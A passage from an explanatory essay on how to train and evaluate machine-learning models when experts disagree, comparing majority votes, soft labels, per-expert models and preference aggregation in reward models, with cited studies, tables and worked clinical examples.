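An outcome must also measure what the experts were asked to judge. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), 11 intensive care consultants graded the same 60 cases from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). The researchers trained models on the grades and tested them on 2,600 records from another hospital, each taken within an hour of the patient's discharge or death. A model trained on the majority vote had an F1 of 0.254, while one trained on a vote among only the consultants whose grading was easiest for a model to reproduce had an F1 of 0.438.

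The scoring explains part of the gap, so this is weaker evidence against a plain vote than it looks. Only an A counted as correct for a patient who went home and only an E for one who died, so every middle grade was marked wrong. In a later test that used five hours of readings per patient, the selected consultants' advantage was large under strict cut-offs and slight under lenient ones. With only 60 training cases, chance could also have had a large effect.

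For some questions, no later fact can show which expert was right. Anaesthetists grade how ill a patient is before surgery, and *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* notes that they often disagree at the boundaries between neighbouring grades. A patient's death during surgery would not prove that the grade should have been III instead of II. Retinopathy grades have the same problem at their boundaries, and the specialists in Krause and colleagues' study resolved many of their differences by agreeing on more precise definitions.

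In such cases, the panel is choosing a rule. Some of the retina specialists wanted to refer any patient with fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), while the limit in the standard protocol was one. The adjudicators used two for the tuning photographs and one for the test photographs. A photograph with deposits at one and a half disc diameters would therefore have had opposite labels in the two sets, each correct under the rule used for that set.

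A common rule is still useful for referrals, because similar patients then get the same referral, but it is much less useful for wording. If a panel decided that every report should say "cardiomegaly" instead of "enlarged cardiac silhouette", a model trained on its decisions would write more uniform reports but would be no better at recognising an enlarged heart.

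## The view that the spread of expert opinion is the target

If the target is the spread of expert opinion, a developer should keep a panel's votes and train on them. A model that gives the disputed films a 0.6 probability of pneumonia would then be right, because 0.6 is the share of radiologists who would report it.

### Disagreement as information about the case

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement between annotators is "signal, not noise", as quoted by Uma and colleagues. Annotators nearly all agree on clear cases and divide on ambiguous ones, so disagreement is evidence that a case is ambiguous. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), which describes a labelling method based on this idea, says that projects usually lose this information because they hire too few annotators to see the range of opinion, take a majority vote, or write strict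 guidelines to keep experts from disagreeing. In 2022, Barbara Plank named well-founded differences of this kind "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*.

Uma and colleagues describe a task in which more detailed guidelines did not settle the hard cases. The task looks trivial, marking each word in a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, but experts and non-experts disagreed about the same kinds of words, such as "stone" in "stone lion", which could be a noun or an adjective. If the differences came from carelessness or vague instructions, better instructions should have removed them.

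Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and hold that for ambiguous data the distribution of answers is itself the ground truth. This is plausible for a borderline category such as atypia, but much less so for pneumonia. A developer who rejects the stronger claim can still keep the votes, since a 60:40 split shows that the film alone doesn't settle the diagnosis.

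### Estimating the spread from a few votes

Soft-label training uses the shares of the votes as the target. For a film with the soft label (0.6, 0.4), the loss is 0.6 times the loss for "pneumonia" plus 0.4 times the loss for "no pneumonia". (Drawing one hard label at random from the votes in each pass gives the same loss on average, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh proved.)

The difficulty is that nobody knows the 0.6. If n readers are drawn at random and a share p of all experts would report pneumonia, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6:

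| Readers | Standard error of the share | Chance that all readers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.07 | practically zero |

Three readers would all agree on more than a quarter of the disputed films. Even with 50 readers, the error would be about seven percentage points.

These errors matter less in training than they appear to in the table, because they largely cancel across similar films. Three readings of each of the 1,000 disputed films give 3,000 votes, so the standard error of the overall vote share is below 0.01. The errors don't cancel for a rare kind of case, or when a developer wants to know how divided experts are about a single film.

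Label smoothing, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes alongside labels from several annotators, is another way to make soft labels and needs no extra readers. It takes a small amount of probability from the recorded answer and spreads it over all the answers. With two answers and a smoothing of 0.1, the recorded answer gets 0.95 on every film, clear or disputed, so smoothing makes a model less confident without providing information about where experts disagree.

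### What a majority vote hides

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out what a developer loses by training on majority votes. In their model, each case is a list of numbers x, and a list of weights θ combines them into a score, ⟨θ, x⟩. A positive score favours one answer and a negative score the other. Each of m labelers independently gives the answer y, which is +1 or −1, with probability

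P(y | x) = σ(y⟨θ, x⟩)

The link function σ turns a score into a probability. It equals one half at a score of zero, so labelers split evenly on borderline cases and agree more as the score moves away from zero. The direction of θ determines which answer is more likely, and its length determines how likely. A calibrated model needs both, while a classifier needs only the direction.

When the developer uses every label and assumes the correct link, training recovers both. When the developer uses majority votes, it recovers the direction but makes θ too long, by a factor that grows roughly with √m. The model has learned how often a panel would vote for an answer, which is a more extreme number than the share of experts who would give it:

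| Experts who would report pneumonia | Panels of 3 that vote for it | Panels of 25 | Panels of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 85% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Larger panels therefore make the model more overconfident about what a single expert would say. The developer can't correct this from the majority labels alone. If 65% of the labels say pneumonia, they could have come from panels of three drawn from experts who split 60:40, or from single readers drawn from experts who split 65:35. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can recover the length of θ from majority votes without knowing the link and the panel size. Even with that knowledge, recovering it gets harder as panels grow, because the majority votes of large panels look almost the same whether 70% or 90% of experts favour an answer.

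Voting also wastes readings. In a standard version of the model with m readers per case, the variance of the estimated direction falls in proportion to 1/m with separate labels but only 1/√m with majority votes. Ignoring constants, a hundred readers per case reduce the variance a hundredfold with separate labels and tenfold with votes. Votes do worse because a large panel's majority is almost certain except on cases near the borderline, and only about one case in √m is near enough to be informative.

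The advantage reverses when the developer assumes the wrong link. This can happen when some labelers are nearly random on hard cases while others stay accurate, so that no single standard curve describes them all. With separate labels, the wrong curve then adds an error that shrinks with more cases but not with more labelers. With majority votes, the variance keeps falling as 1/√m, because the vote depends mainly on which side of the borderline a case lies, and that is the same under every link in the model. Cheng and colleagues also show that a developer can recover the faster rate by estimating the links, or each labeler's reliability, from the data.

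They tested the predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels each, and on 441 disputed photographs from CIFAR-10H. On both sets, training on separate labels gave better calibration and fewer classification errors than training on majority votes. On all of CIFAR-10H they saw little difference, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the photographs.

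Cheng and colleagues' theory doesn't fully represent legitimate disagreement, because it assumes that every labeler has the same borderline. It doesn't cover a strict radiologist who reports faint shadows that colleagues leave out. The disagreement it describes is closer to random error around a shared standard, so their results are a reason to keep separate labels even if one thinks disagreement is noise.

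### Experiments with soft labels

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*. They tested 14 training methods on six text datasets with six metrics, using both small language models and the larger LLaMA 3. Some metrics compared the model's top answer with the majority's, and others compared its probabilities with the full spread of answers.

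Two of the simplest methods, ordinary soft-label training and treating every annotation as a separate training example, did best. Each substantially outperformed majority-vote training in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. Most of the exceptions for soft labels involved LLaMA and metrics that count only the top answer, so a developer who needs only the top answer has less to gain.

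Experts had labelled four of the six datasets. For one of these, practising lawyers had sorted 11,000 requests for legal help into 33 areas of law. An average of 5.5 lawyers labelled each request, and their agreement was modest (an alpha of 0.454). Kurniawan and colleagues then asked 18 lawyers to compare the outputs of pairs of methods without relying on the earlier labels. For the methods based on LLaMA, the lawyers' preferences had almost no relation to the scores for top answers, but followed two of the scores for matching the spread. This evidence is useful because soft labels might otherwise look good only on metrics designed to reward them.

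Singh and colleagues made a narrower comparison, training a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network with either soft labels or majority votes. The table gives averages over ten runs. KL divergence measures the distance from the annotators' answers, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Answers per item | KL, majority vote | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, soft labels |
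|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness of texts | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Disputed photographs | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

The paper reports that KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but that is the figure for the photographs alone, and the three reductions average about 20%. It also reports that the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' rose by 61% on average, but the correlations were still low on the two text datasets, at 0.28 and 0.29. Soft labels brought the models closer to human opinion, but the models were still not good at predicting which texts divide people.

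Part of the benefit in such experiments might come from using new votes to correct wrong labels, which improves the model even if the new labels are hard. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated this effect from the effect of soft labels. They collected about six new judgments per image for a set of handwritten digits and a set of artificial images that blend two digits. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained networks on the original labels, the new majority votes and the new soft labels.

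The new votes changed the leading answer for about a third of the blended images. Where the annotators were unanimous, correcting the labels raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points, and softening them added another 4 to 7. Comparing only the original labels with the soft ones would have made the whole gain look like an effect of softening. The next table shows the effect of softening alone for the most capable of the three networks.

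| Images | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority vote | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, unanimous | 93.5% | 95.2% | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| Handwritten, disputed | 73.7% | 76.6% | 1.661 | 0.669 |
| Blended, unanimous | 92.5% | 96.5% | 0.266 | 0.262 |
| Blended, disputed | 60.7% | 65.1% | 0.905 | 0.479 |

Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that human soft labels help mainly as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training labels too confidently. Accuracy rose by a few points, while the distance between the model's predictions and human opinion on disputed images fell by about half or more. Results also varied less between training runs.

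This largely agrees with Singh and colleagues, who found better probabilities on all three datasets and better accuracy on only one. The digit experiment suggests that soft labels do more than lower confidence, which smoothing could do without paying more readers. On the handwritten digits, the correlation between the network's confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority votes, so the network had learned something about which images were hard for people. On the blended images, a network trained on soft labels generated by another model showed almost no such relationship.

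Pavlovic and colleagues warn against extending their results to medical images. Uma and colleagues found that soft labels outperformed even adjudicated labels when a dataset was large and had many judgments per item from good annotators. Few medical archives meet these conditions. On datasets that didn't meet them, a combination of adjudicated and soft labels usually gave the most accurate top answers.

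### A skin lesion with several plausible diagnoses

Dermatologists often write down several possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, so even one reader supplies some of the spread. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied photographs that dermatologists had labelled this way, choosing from 419 skin conditions. For one lesion, the six lists were:

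1. pyogenic granuloma, then haemangioma, then melanoma
2. angiokeratoma, then atypical mole
3. haemangioma, then a tie between mole, melanoma and bruising
4. a tie between haemangioma, melanoma and skin tag
5. melanoma
6. haemangioma, then melanoma, then mole

A haemangioma is a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma is a dangerous cancer. The usual way to combine dermatologists' ranked lists of possible conditions gives a condition 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. If tied conditions share a rank, haemangioma gets 3.5 points (30% of the total) and melanoma gets 3.33 (29%). A developer who keeps only the top answer would record a harmless lesion, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma.

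With so few readers, the combined shares are uncertain. Stutz and colleagues therefore calculate a range of shares that could plausibly have produced the lists, and count how often each condition ranks first. The same idea applies to the pneumonia films. If every possible share is equally likely beforehand, two votes out of three for pneumonia give a 69% chance that most experts would report it, and thirty out of fifty give about 92%. Stutz and colleagues' method also has a setting for how much to trust the readers, which they vary because they see no reliable way to choose its value.

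For at least a quarter of the cases, the leading diagnosis was seriously uncertain. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk helped, but many cases still had support for more than one level. That matters because the advice to see a specialist depends on the risk level.

A list of possible diagnoses can also be too short if a developer tests it against voted labels. Stutz et al. (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, adjusted such lists to include the voted label 72% of the time. The lists fell short of that target by 10% on average when measured against the experts' own annotations.

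### Using the spread to refer or test

Suppose that missing a melanoma does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral. A doctor should then refer the patient whenever the probability of melanoma exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A doctor following the model would refer this patient if it gave melanoma a 29% probability, but would send the patient home if it confidently answered "haemangioma".

However, the 29% is a share of opinion, and the doctor needs the probability of disease. A hospital could use past biopsies to check how often lesions that drew that much suspicion were melanoma. Referral would still be right if 10% of them were, but not if only 2% were.

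The spread can also show when a further test is worthwhile. Suppose unnecessary antibiotics cause 1 unit of harm, a missed pneumonia causes 4, and a CT scan that settles the question causes 0.2. If p is the probability of pneumonia, treating without a scan causes 1 − p units of harm on average, and sending the patient home causes 4p. The scan is the best choice whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.8. A model that gives the disputed films 0.6 would recommend scanning, while one trained on the votes of very large panels would give them 0.98 and recommend antibiotics. The range is wide enough that the share of experts who see pneumonia can be a rough estimate of its probability, since a scan would still be best if only 30% of these patients had it.

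### Errors in the spread, and the need for one answer

Soft labels reproduce experts' mistakes along with their opinions. If one in ten radiologists overlooks a fracture that all of them would recognize on reflection, a model trained on the spread learns a probability of 0.9, as if the oversight were a minority opinion. The problem is worse when most experts make the same mistake. In Hekler and colleagues' experiment, most of the dermatologists misjudged many of the same lesions, and training on their exact split would not have corrected that.

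Stutz and colleagues showed two dermatologists cases with especially uncertain diagnoses. The dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to inconclusive images or missing information, and only a little to annotators' mistakes. This is some evidence that plain errors are uncommon in disputed cases, but the exercise was informal, and a reviewer who sees only the finished lists may not be able to tell a careless diagnosis from a considered one. A developer can remove the mistakes found in a second review before calculating the shares, so the spread view is compatible with some adjudication.

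The objection that a clinic needs one answer is weaker. A clinic can turn a spread into one answer by weighing the consequences of each kind of error, as in the examples above, and two clinics that weigh them differently can use the same model. Neither can recover the spread from a model that learned only the majority's answer. Written reports are harder to handle this way, because sampled reports can contradict each other. The model would have to learn to write that the film is equivocal, though perhaps few of the original reports say so.

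A more serious problem is that the spread depends on who counts as an expert. If six of ten radiologists report a shadow on a film and the developer adds ten trainees who would all call it clear, the target falls from 0.6 to 0.3 although the film hasn't changed. A target of 0.6 could also arise either because six of the ten radiologists always report this kind of shadow and four never do, or because all ten report it 60% of the time. In the first case the patient's report depends on which radiologist reads the film, and in the second it depends on chance, whoever reads it.

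## The view that each expert should be learned separately

If each of the ten radiologists is consistent in their own readings, a target of 0.6 describes none of them. A model could instead learn each radiologist's judgment separately, predict who would report pneumonia on a given film, and combine those predictions only when someone needs a single answer.

People who hold this view mainly object that pooled training gives the most weight to whoever labelled the most cases. In the earlier example, one radiologist reads 5,000 films a year and another reads 500. If the first reports a faint shadow 30% of the time and the second 70%, and the shadow is equally common in both workloads, a pooled model learns a reporting rate of (5,000 × 0.3 + 500 × 0.7) / 5,500 ≈ 0.34. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that keeping every label instead of a majority vote doesn't remove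 this problem, because a model still reduces its loss most by predicting the largest group well.

A simple correction, used in *Learn2Agree* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021), is to average the loss over each expert's own cases first and then over the experts. The two radiologists then count equally, and the model learns 0.5. But each of the 500 films now counts ten times as much, and so do any mistakes in reading them. The correction also balances experts over the whole archive but not for each kind of film. If difficult films make up 90% of a specialist's work and 5% of a generalist's, the specialist has 18 times as much influence on them. The model also still learns a single number for two radiologists who disagree.

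### An error table for each expert

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trace research on modelling individual experts to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated how accurate each one was. Their method gives every expert an error table, which lists how often the expert records each answer when a given answer is true. For three radiologists it might look like this:

| Radiologist | Reports pneumonia when it is present | Reports pneumonia when it is absent |
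|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 2% |

Suppose half the patients have pneumonia and the radiologists err independently. If A and B report pneumonia and C does not, the probability of those reports is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324 for a patient with pneumonia and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.245 for a patient without it. The probability that the patient has pneumonia is therefore 0.324 / 0.569 ≈ 57%. If A and C report it and B does not, the same calculation gives 0.054 / 0.059 ≈ 92%. Both votes are two to one for pneumonia, but a positive report from C is much stronger evidence than one from A or B because C rarely reports pneumonia in patients who don't have it.

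Nobody knows the true answers at the start, so the method starts by treating the majority votes as provisional answers and calculating each expert's table from them. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer for every case, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

Estimating each radiologist's error rates takes several readings per case, because with only one, those rates can't be separated from the rate of disease. The method also counts every departure from the estimated truth as an error, so a radiologist with an unusual but defensible threshold looks unreliable.

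### One network with an output for each expert

Guan and colleagues built a network that predicts each doctor's opinion. They had 126,522 photographs of the retina, each graded for diabetic retinopathy by at least one of 54 ophthalmologists or final-year trainees. The doctors matched one another's grades only 55.4% of the time, and their own earlier grades 70.7% of the time.

The researchers used one image network for all the doctors. The 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs each had their own output layer, and the other 24 shared one. For each training photograph, the researchers corrected only the outputs for the doctors who had graded it, using those doctors' grades. For a new photograph, they averaged all 31 predictions.

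They then froze the doctor models and learned a weight for each. For every training photograph, they combined the predictions for the doctors who had *not* graded it and adjusted the weights so that the result better matched the grades of those who had. Three retina specialists settled the grades for the 3,547 test photographs by discussion.

| Method | Error on five grades | AUC, moderate disease or worse |
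|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on the average opinion | 23.83% | 0.971 |
| One output, trained on labels corrected for each doctor's reliability | 23.74% | 0.970 |
| 31 doctor outputs, averaged equally | 21.86% | 0.973 |
| 31 doctor outputs, one learned weight each | 20.58% | 0.975 |
| 31 doctor outputs, weights that vary with the photograph | 20.63% | 0.974 |

Separate outputs reduced the error by about two percentage points, and adding the weights reduced it by another 1.3. Correcting the labels beforehand, with a later method related to Dawid and Skene's, barely helped. Guan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra information in knowing who gave each grade. Equal averaging may also have helped by removing the extra influence of the doctors who graded the most.

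The researchers scored only the combined prediction, so their results show that doctors' identities help a model find an agreed answer, but not how well each output predicts its own doctor's grades. The weights also favour doctors whose models help predict their colleagues' grades, so a doctor who regularly sees what the others miss could lose influence.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports that models of individual annotators matched or outperformed the baselines on seven subjective language tasks. The models' uncertainty estimates also tracked disagreement among annotators more closely than the usual estimates did.

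A model with a separate output for each expert can still misrepresent how much the experts agree with one another. In *Let's agree to disagree*, Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues (2019) had six raters classify 2,202 tiny brain lesions from 16 people. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.47 to 0.92. A model that learned only the six sets of labels exaggerated this pattern of agreement. The exaggeration decreased when the researchers also trained the model to predict the consensus and penalised any gap between that prediction and the average of its six rater predictions. The test covered only two people's scans, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

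The model also identified two raters with inconsistent labels, and both said they had undergone clinical retraining. A model with one output per expert relies on each expert having stable habits, which retraining can change.

### Learning readers' habits from one label per image

Most archives have only one reading per case, which rules out Dawid and Skene's original method. Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from multiple annotators for medical image segmentation*, get around this by comparing similar images that different people have outlined. One part of their network estimates the correct label for each pixel, and another estimates each reader's error table there. Multiplying the two predicts what a particular reader would draw:

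reader's predicted labels = reader's error table × estimated correct labels

As with the pneumonia reports, many combinations of error rates and correct labels fit the same drawings. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that favours the combination with the least reliable readers. They prove that this recovers the relevant part of the tables if, among other conditions, readers on average favour the correct label. But they assume each pixel has one correct label, so their method treats legitimate disagreement as reader error.

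The table gives overlap with the correct outline, where 100 is a perfect match. STAPLE is a standard method that estimates readers' reliability separately for every image.

| Images | Ordinary network, one outline per image | STAPLE, one outline | Learned error tables, one outline | STAPLE, all outlines | Learned error tables, all outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 32.8 | 54.1 | 76.5 | 78.0 | 82.9 |
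| Multiple sclerosis lesions | 27.4 | 35.7 | 56.4 | 55.1 | 67.6 |
| Brain tumours | 36.1 | 38.7 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 53.5 |

With one outline per image, the new method did about as well as STAPLE did with all of them. This is encouraging for single-reference archives, but the readers in these tests were artificial. The researchers had distorted correct outlines to imitate people who draw too much or too little, and real readers' habits are much less regular. On a new set of multiple sclerosis scans outlined by three radiologists, the method scored 69.8 and the better version of STAPLE scored 61.3, but every image in that test had all three outlines.

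### Choosing whose judgments count

Some datasets have too many annotators for each to have a separate output. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Each comment had five ratings, and most people had rated only about 20 comments. The researchers therefore gave the model each comment with the annotator's identity and details such as the annotator's gender, race and political affiliation. The model learns a short list of numbers for each person, as a film recommendation system does for each viewer, so its predictions for one person also draw on data from people with similar ratings.

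An ordinary model's predictions missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding only the group details reduced this to 0.81, and adding identities as well reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from capturing individual differences that the groups didn't explain. The ordinary model was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. With identities included, these errors fell to 0.65 and 0.62.

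The user then chooses a jury, for example twelve seats divided equally between men and women. The system fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median result. It can also search for the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the decision.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The share of non-White members in the juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Not all of that difference comes from the choice of jurors, because the comparison also changed the type of model. The verdicts differed more often on divisive comments, where pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time,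 compared with 37.2% elsewhere.

A hospital could use the same method to predict how a panel of chest specialists would read an X-ray that a generalist read. Gordon and colleagues suggest medical uses but tested the method only on toxicity detection. The predictions would be least reliable where specialists and generalists read different kinds of cases, because the model would have few examples of specialists' opinions on routine X-rays.

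### Learning how annotators explain their labels

Two experts can give the same label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) examines how annotators explain whether one sentence follows from another, and finds that they have distinct styles of reasoning. Annotators who reasoned the same way were likely to choose the same label, but a shared label was a weaker sign of shared reasoning.

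In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such habits are stable enough to learn. They used sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI*, which four annotators had labelled, explaining each label. A classifier given one label and its explanation identified the annotator 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of 50, it was right 96.4% of the time. Averaging helps because the topic of the sentences obscures most of a person's style in a single explanation.

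The researchers then trained a separate small set of added weights for each annotator. With these weights, one of their two language models predicted the annotator's label 63.8% of the time, compared with 54.5% for a prompt containing 50 of the person's examples and a written profile. A single model that received the annotator's identity as an input distinguished the four people much less clearly.

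Chen and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the annotator's own explanation to another annotator's explanation of the same label. This made the outputs slightly more recognisable, but another language model still matched an output to the correct one of the four annotators only 32.8% of the time. Label accuracy fell slightly, to 62.7%.

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) reports a far larger benefit on the same data. The F1 score for predicting each annotator's labels rose from 70.5 to 93.9 when the model also generated explanations. The training prompts contained the annotator's actual labels. At test time, a simpler version of the system received only a classifier's predictions in their place, yet it scored 92.3. It is unclear how writing an explanation could correct so many of those predictions.

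### Preference training with one judge per comparison

In preference training, one person usually judges each pair of answers, and developers pool the judgments without the judges' names. A reward model gives each answer a score u(a) and predicts that people prefer a to b with probability σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what these scores mean when the judges want different things.

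As with the pneumonia labels, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the observed one. If all pairs are compared equally often, the loss is lowest when the two balance for every answer a:

Σ σ(u(a) − u(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

The sums run over the other answers b, and p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b. The left side increases with u(a), so an answer gets a higher score than another exactly when it wins a larger share of its comparisons. This is the Borda count, a well-known voting rule. (Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result with a small added penalty that keeps the scores finite.)

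*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally large groups judge summaries. Suppose people always choose the summary they value more and toss a coin if they value two equally.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
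| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Medium beats short in groups A and C and beats long in groups B and C, so it wins two-thirds of its comparisons. Short wins a third of its comparisons with medium and half of those with long, for an average of 42%. The reward model scores medium 0.69 higher than the others, since σ(0.69) ≈ 2/3, even though medium has the lowest average value.

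The developer can't detect this from the comparisons, which don't show how strongly people feel. If the two 4s in the table were 1.5, everyone would make the same choices, but the average values would be 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and medium would be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such data. Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to people who choose with some randomness.

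Borda count can harm a minority with a lot at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from wealthy families and prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students badly. But the researchers also warn that giving full weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

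The ranking also depends on which answers the developer chooses to compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated how groups of Americans valued the options in 1,519 survey questions. For 306 of those questions, changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy doesn't require knowing who made each judgment. Their model learns a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range suggests that people judged the answer by different standards, though it doesn't show who used which standard. They tested the model on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit harm. Ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13.4%, while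 accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### What a little identity information recovers

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can learn more just by knowing that two judgments came from the same person. Suppose 60% of judgments favour one answer. If everyone favours it 60% of the time, a person who judges two comparisons favours it both times with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If six in ten people always favour it and the rest never do, the probability is 0.6. Subtracting 0.36 from each probability gives the variance between people, which is 0 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. The same calculation would show which of these patterns produced the radiologists' 60:40 split.

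The researchers use this variance to correct direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction is approximate. Finding the answers with the highest average value requires more information, such as a judgment from every type of person on every comparison.

Even then, their exact method learns only from unanimous comparisons. Suppose three types of people favour an answer with odds of 9:1, 1:2 and 1:2. When all three agree, the odds that they favour it are 9 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 9:4. The first type's strong preference outweighs the mild preferences of the other two, as it should if the goal is average value. But the three agree on only about 14% of such comparisons, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind must also discard comparisons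 that aren't unanimous to find the right answer reliably.

In a test with three simulated types, which preferred long, short or medium-length text, the trained language model's ranking matched the average value on 71.7% of comparisons, up from 67.4% with ordinary training. The researchers suggest a more practical alternative, which is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores. This uses all the data but takes more computation and storage.

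### What separate models cost

A developer can't model experts individually unless the archive records who they were. The public lung-scan collection that Zhang and colleagues used has outlines from four radiologists but doesn't identify them. Recording identities also creates a privacy risk. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover annotators' personal details, and Chen and colleagues say that modeling individual annotators requires their consent.

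Learning each expert separately also requires enough cases from each one. Guan and colleagues set the minimum at 1,000 photographs, and Chen and colleagues had several hundred annotations per person. Gordon and colleagues used only about 20 by relying heavily on data from similar people, which could erase an unusual person's views. As a compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trains one model for each cluster of annotators who tend to agree. It reports better results than either majority votes or a model per annotator, with less computation for training. A newly hired radiologist would still have no model until they had written enough reports, unless the developer assigned them to a cluster.

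Finally, someone has to decide how much each expert's opinion counts. Ten perfect models of the ten radiologists would still split six to four on a disputed film. If the four who would not report pneumonia are chest specialists and the hospital counts their opinions twice, support for pneumonia falls from 60% to 43% (6/14), and the leading answer changes. Pooled training also weights the radiologists, by the number of films each one happened to read. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can object to it.

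## The view that any acceptable answer will do

If a hospital only needs a report that qualified radiologists would accept, it matters less how much each expert's opinion counts. On this view, a model is adequate whether it always or never reports pneumonia on the disputed films, provided those radiologists would accept either report.

Joshi and colleagues argue for this standard in general. They train a model on demonstrations, each showing one member of an acceptable set, and judge it by its value, which is the share of its answers to new inputs that are acceptable. They ask for

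value of the model ≥ value of the expert − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. How often experts choose each acceptable answer doesn't enter into it.

A model can meet this standard even where copying the experts is impossible. Suppose every answer to every question is acceptable. Any model then has a perfect value without training, but no amount of data reveals which answer an expert would prefer on a question nobody has asked yet. Competition mathematics is a more realistic case, since any correct proof wins the medal. (Copying the spread is still the right aim when someone needs to know how opinion divides, though Joshi and colleagues would rather have the model express its uncertainty in one fuller answer.)

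### Simple experts or simple rules

To learn from a limited number of examples, a developer has to assume that something about the problem is simple. The theory behind ordinary fine-tuning assumes that the expert's way of choosing answers belongs to a limited set of candidates, Π. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the true rule for which answers are acceptable belongs to a limited set of candidate rules, R. In mathematics, that means modelling what makes a solution correct rather than how particular students write their solutions.

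If the list of habits is short, the usual method, maximum likelihood, works. It picks the habit that gives the recorded answers the highest probability, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy. When the expert's answers are always acceptable, the model's error shrinks roughly as log |Π| divided by the number of demonstrations, where |Π| is the number of habits on the list.

The assumption about rules is weaker than the one about habits. A developer can turn each habit into a rule that accepts whatever an expert with that habit might write, so a short list of habits yields an equally short list of rules. But a short list of rules doesn't imply a short list of habits, because even a single rule that accepts two reports is compatible with any number of habits. For example, an expert might write the first report 60% of the time on one film, 35% on the next and never on a third.

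### How maximum likelihood can fail

Suppose there are only two candidate rules. Under the first, 0 is the only correct answer to any question. Under the second, 0 and 1 are both correct. If the first rule is true, every demonstration shows 0, which fits both rules.

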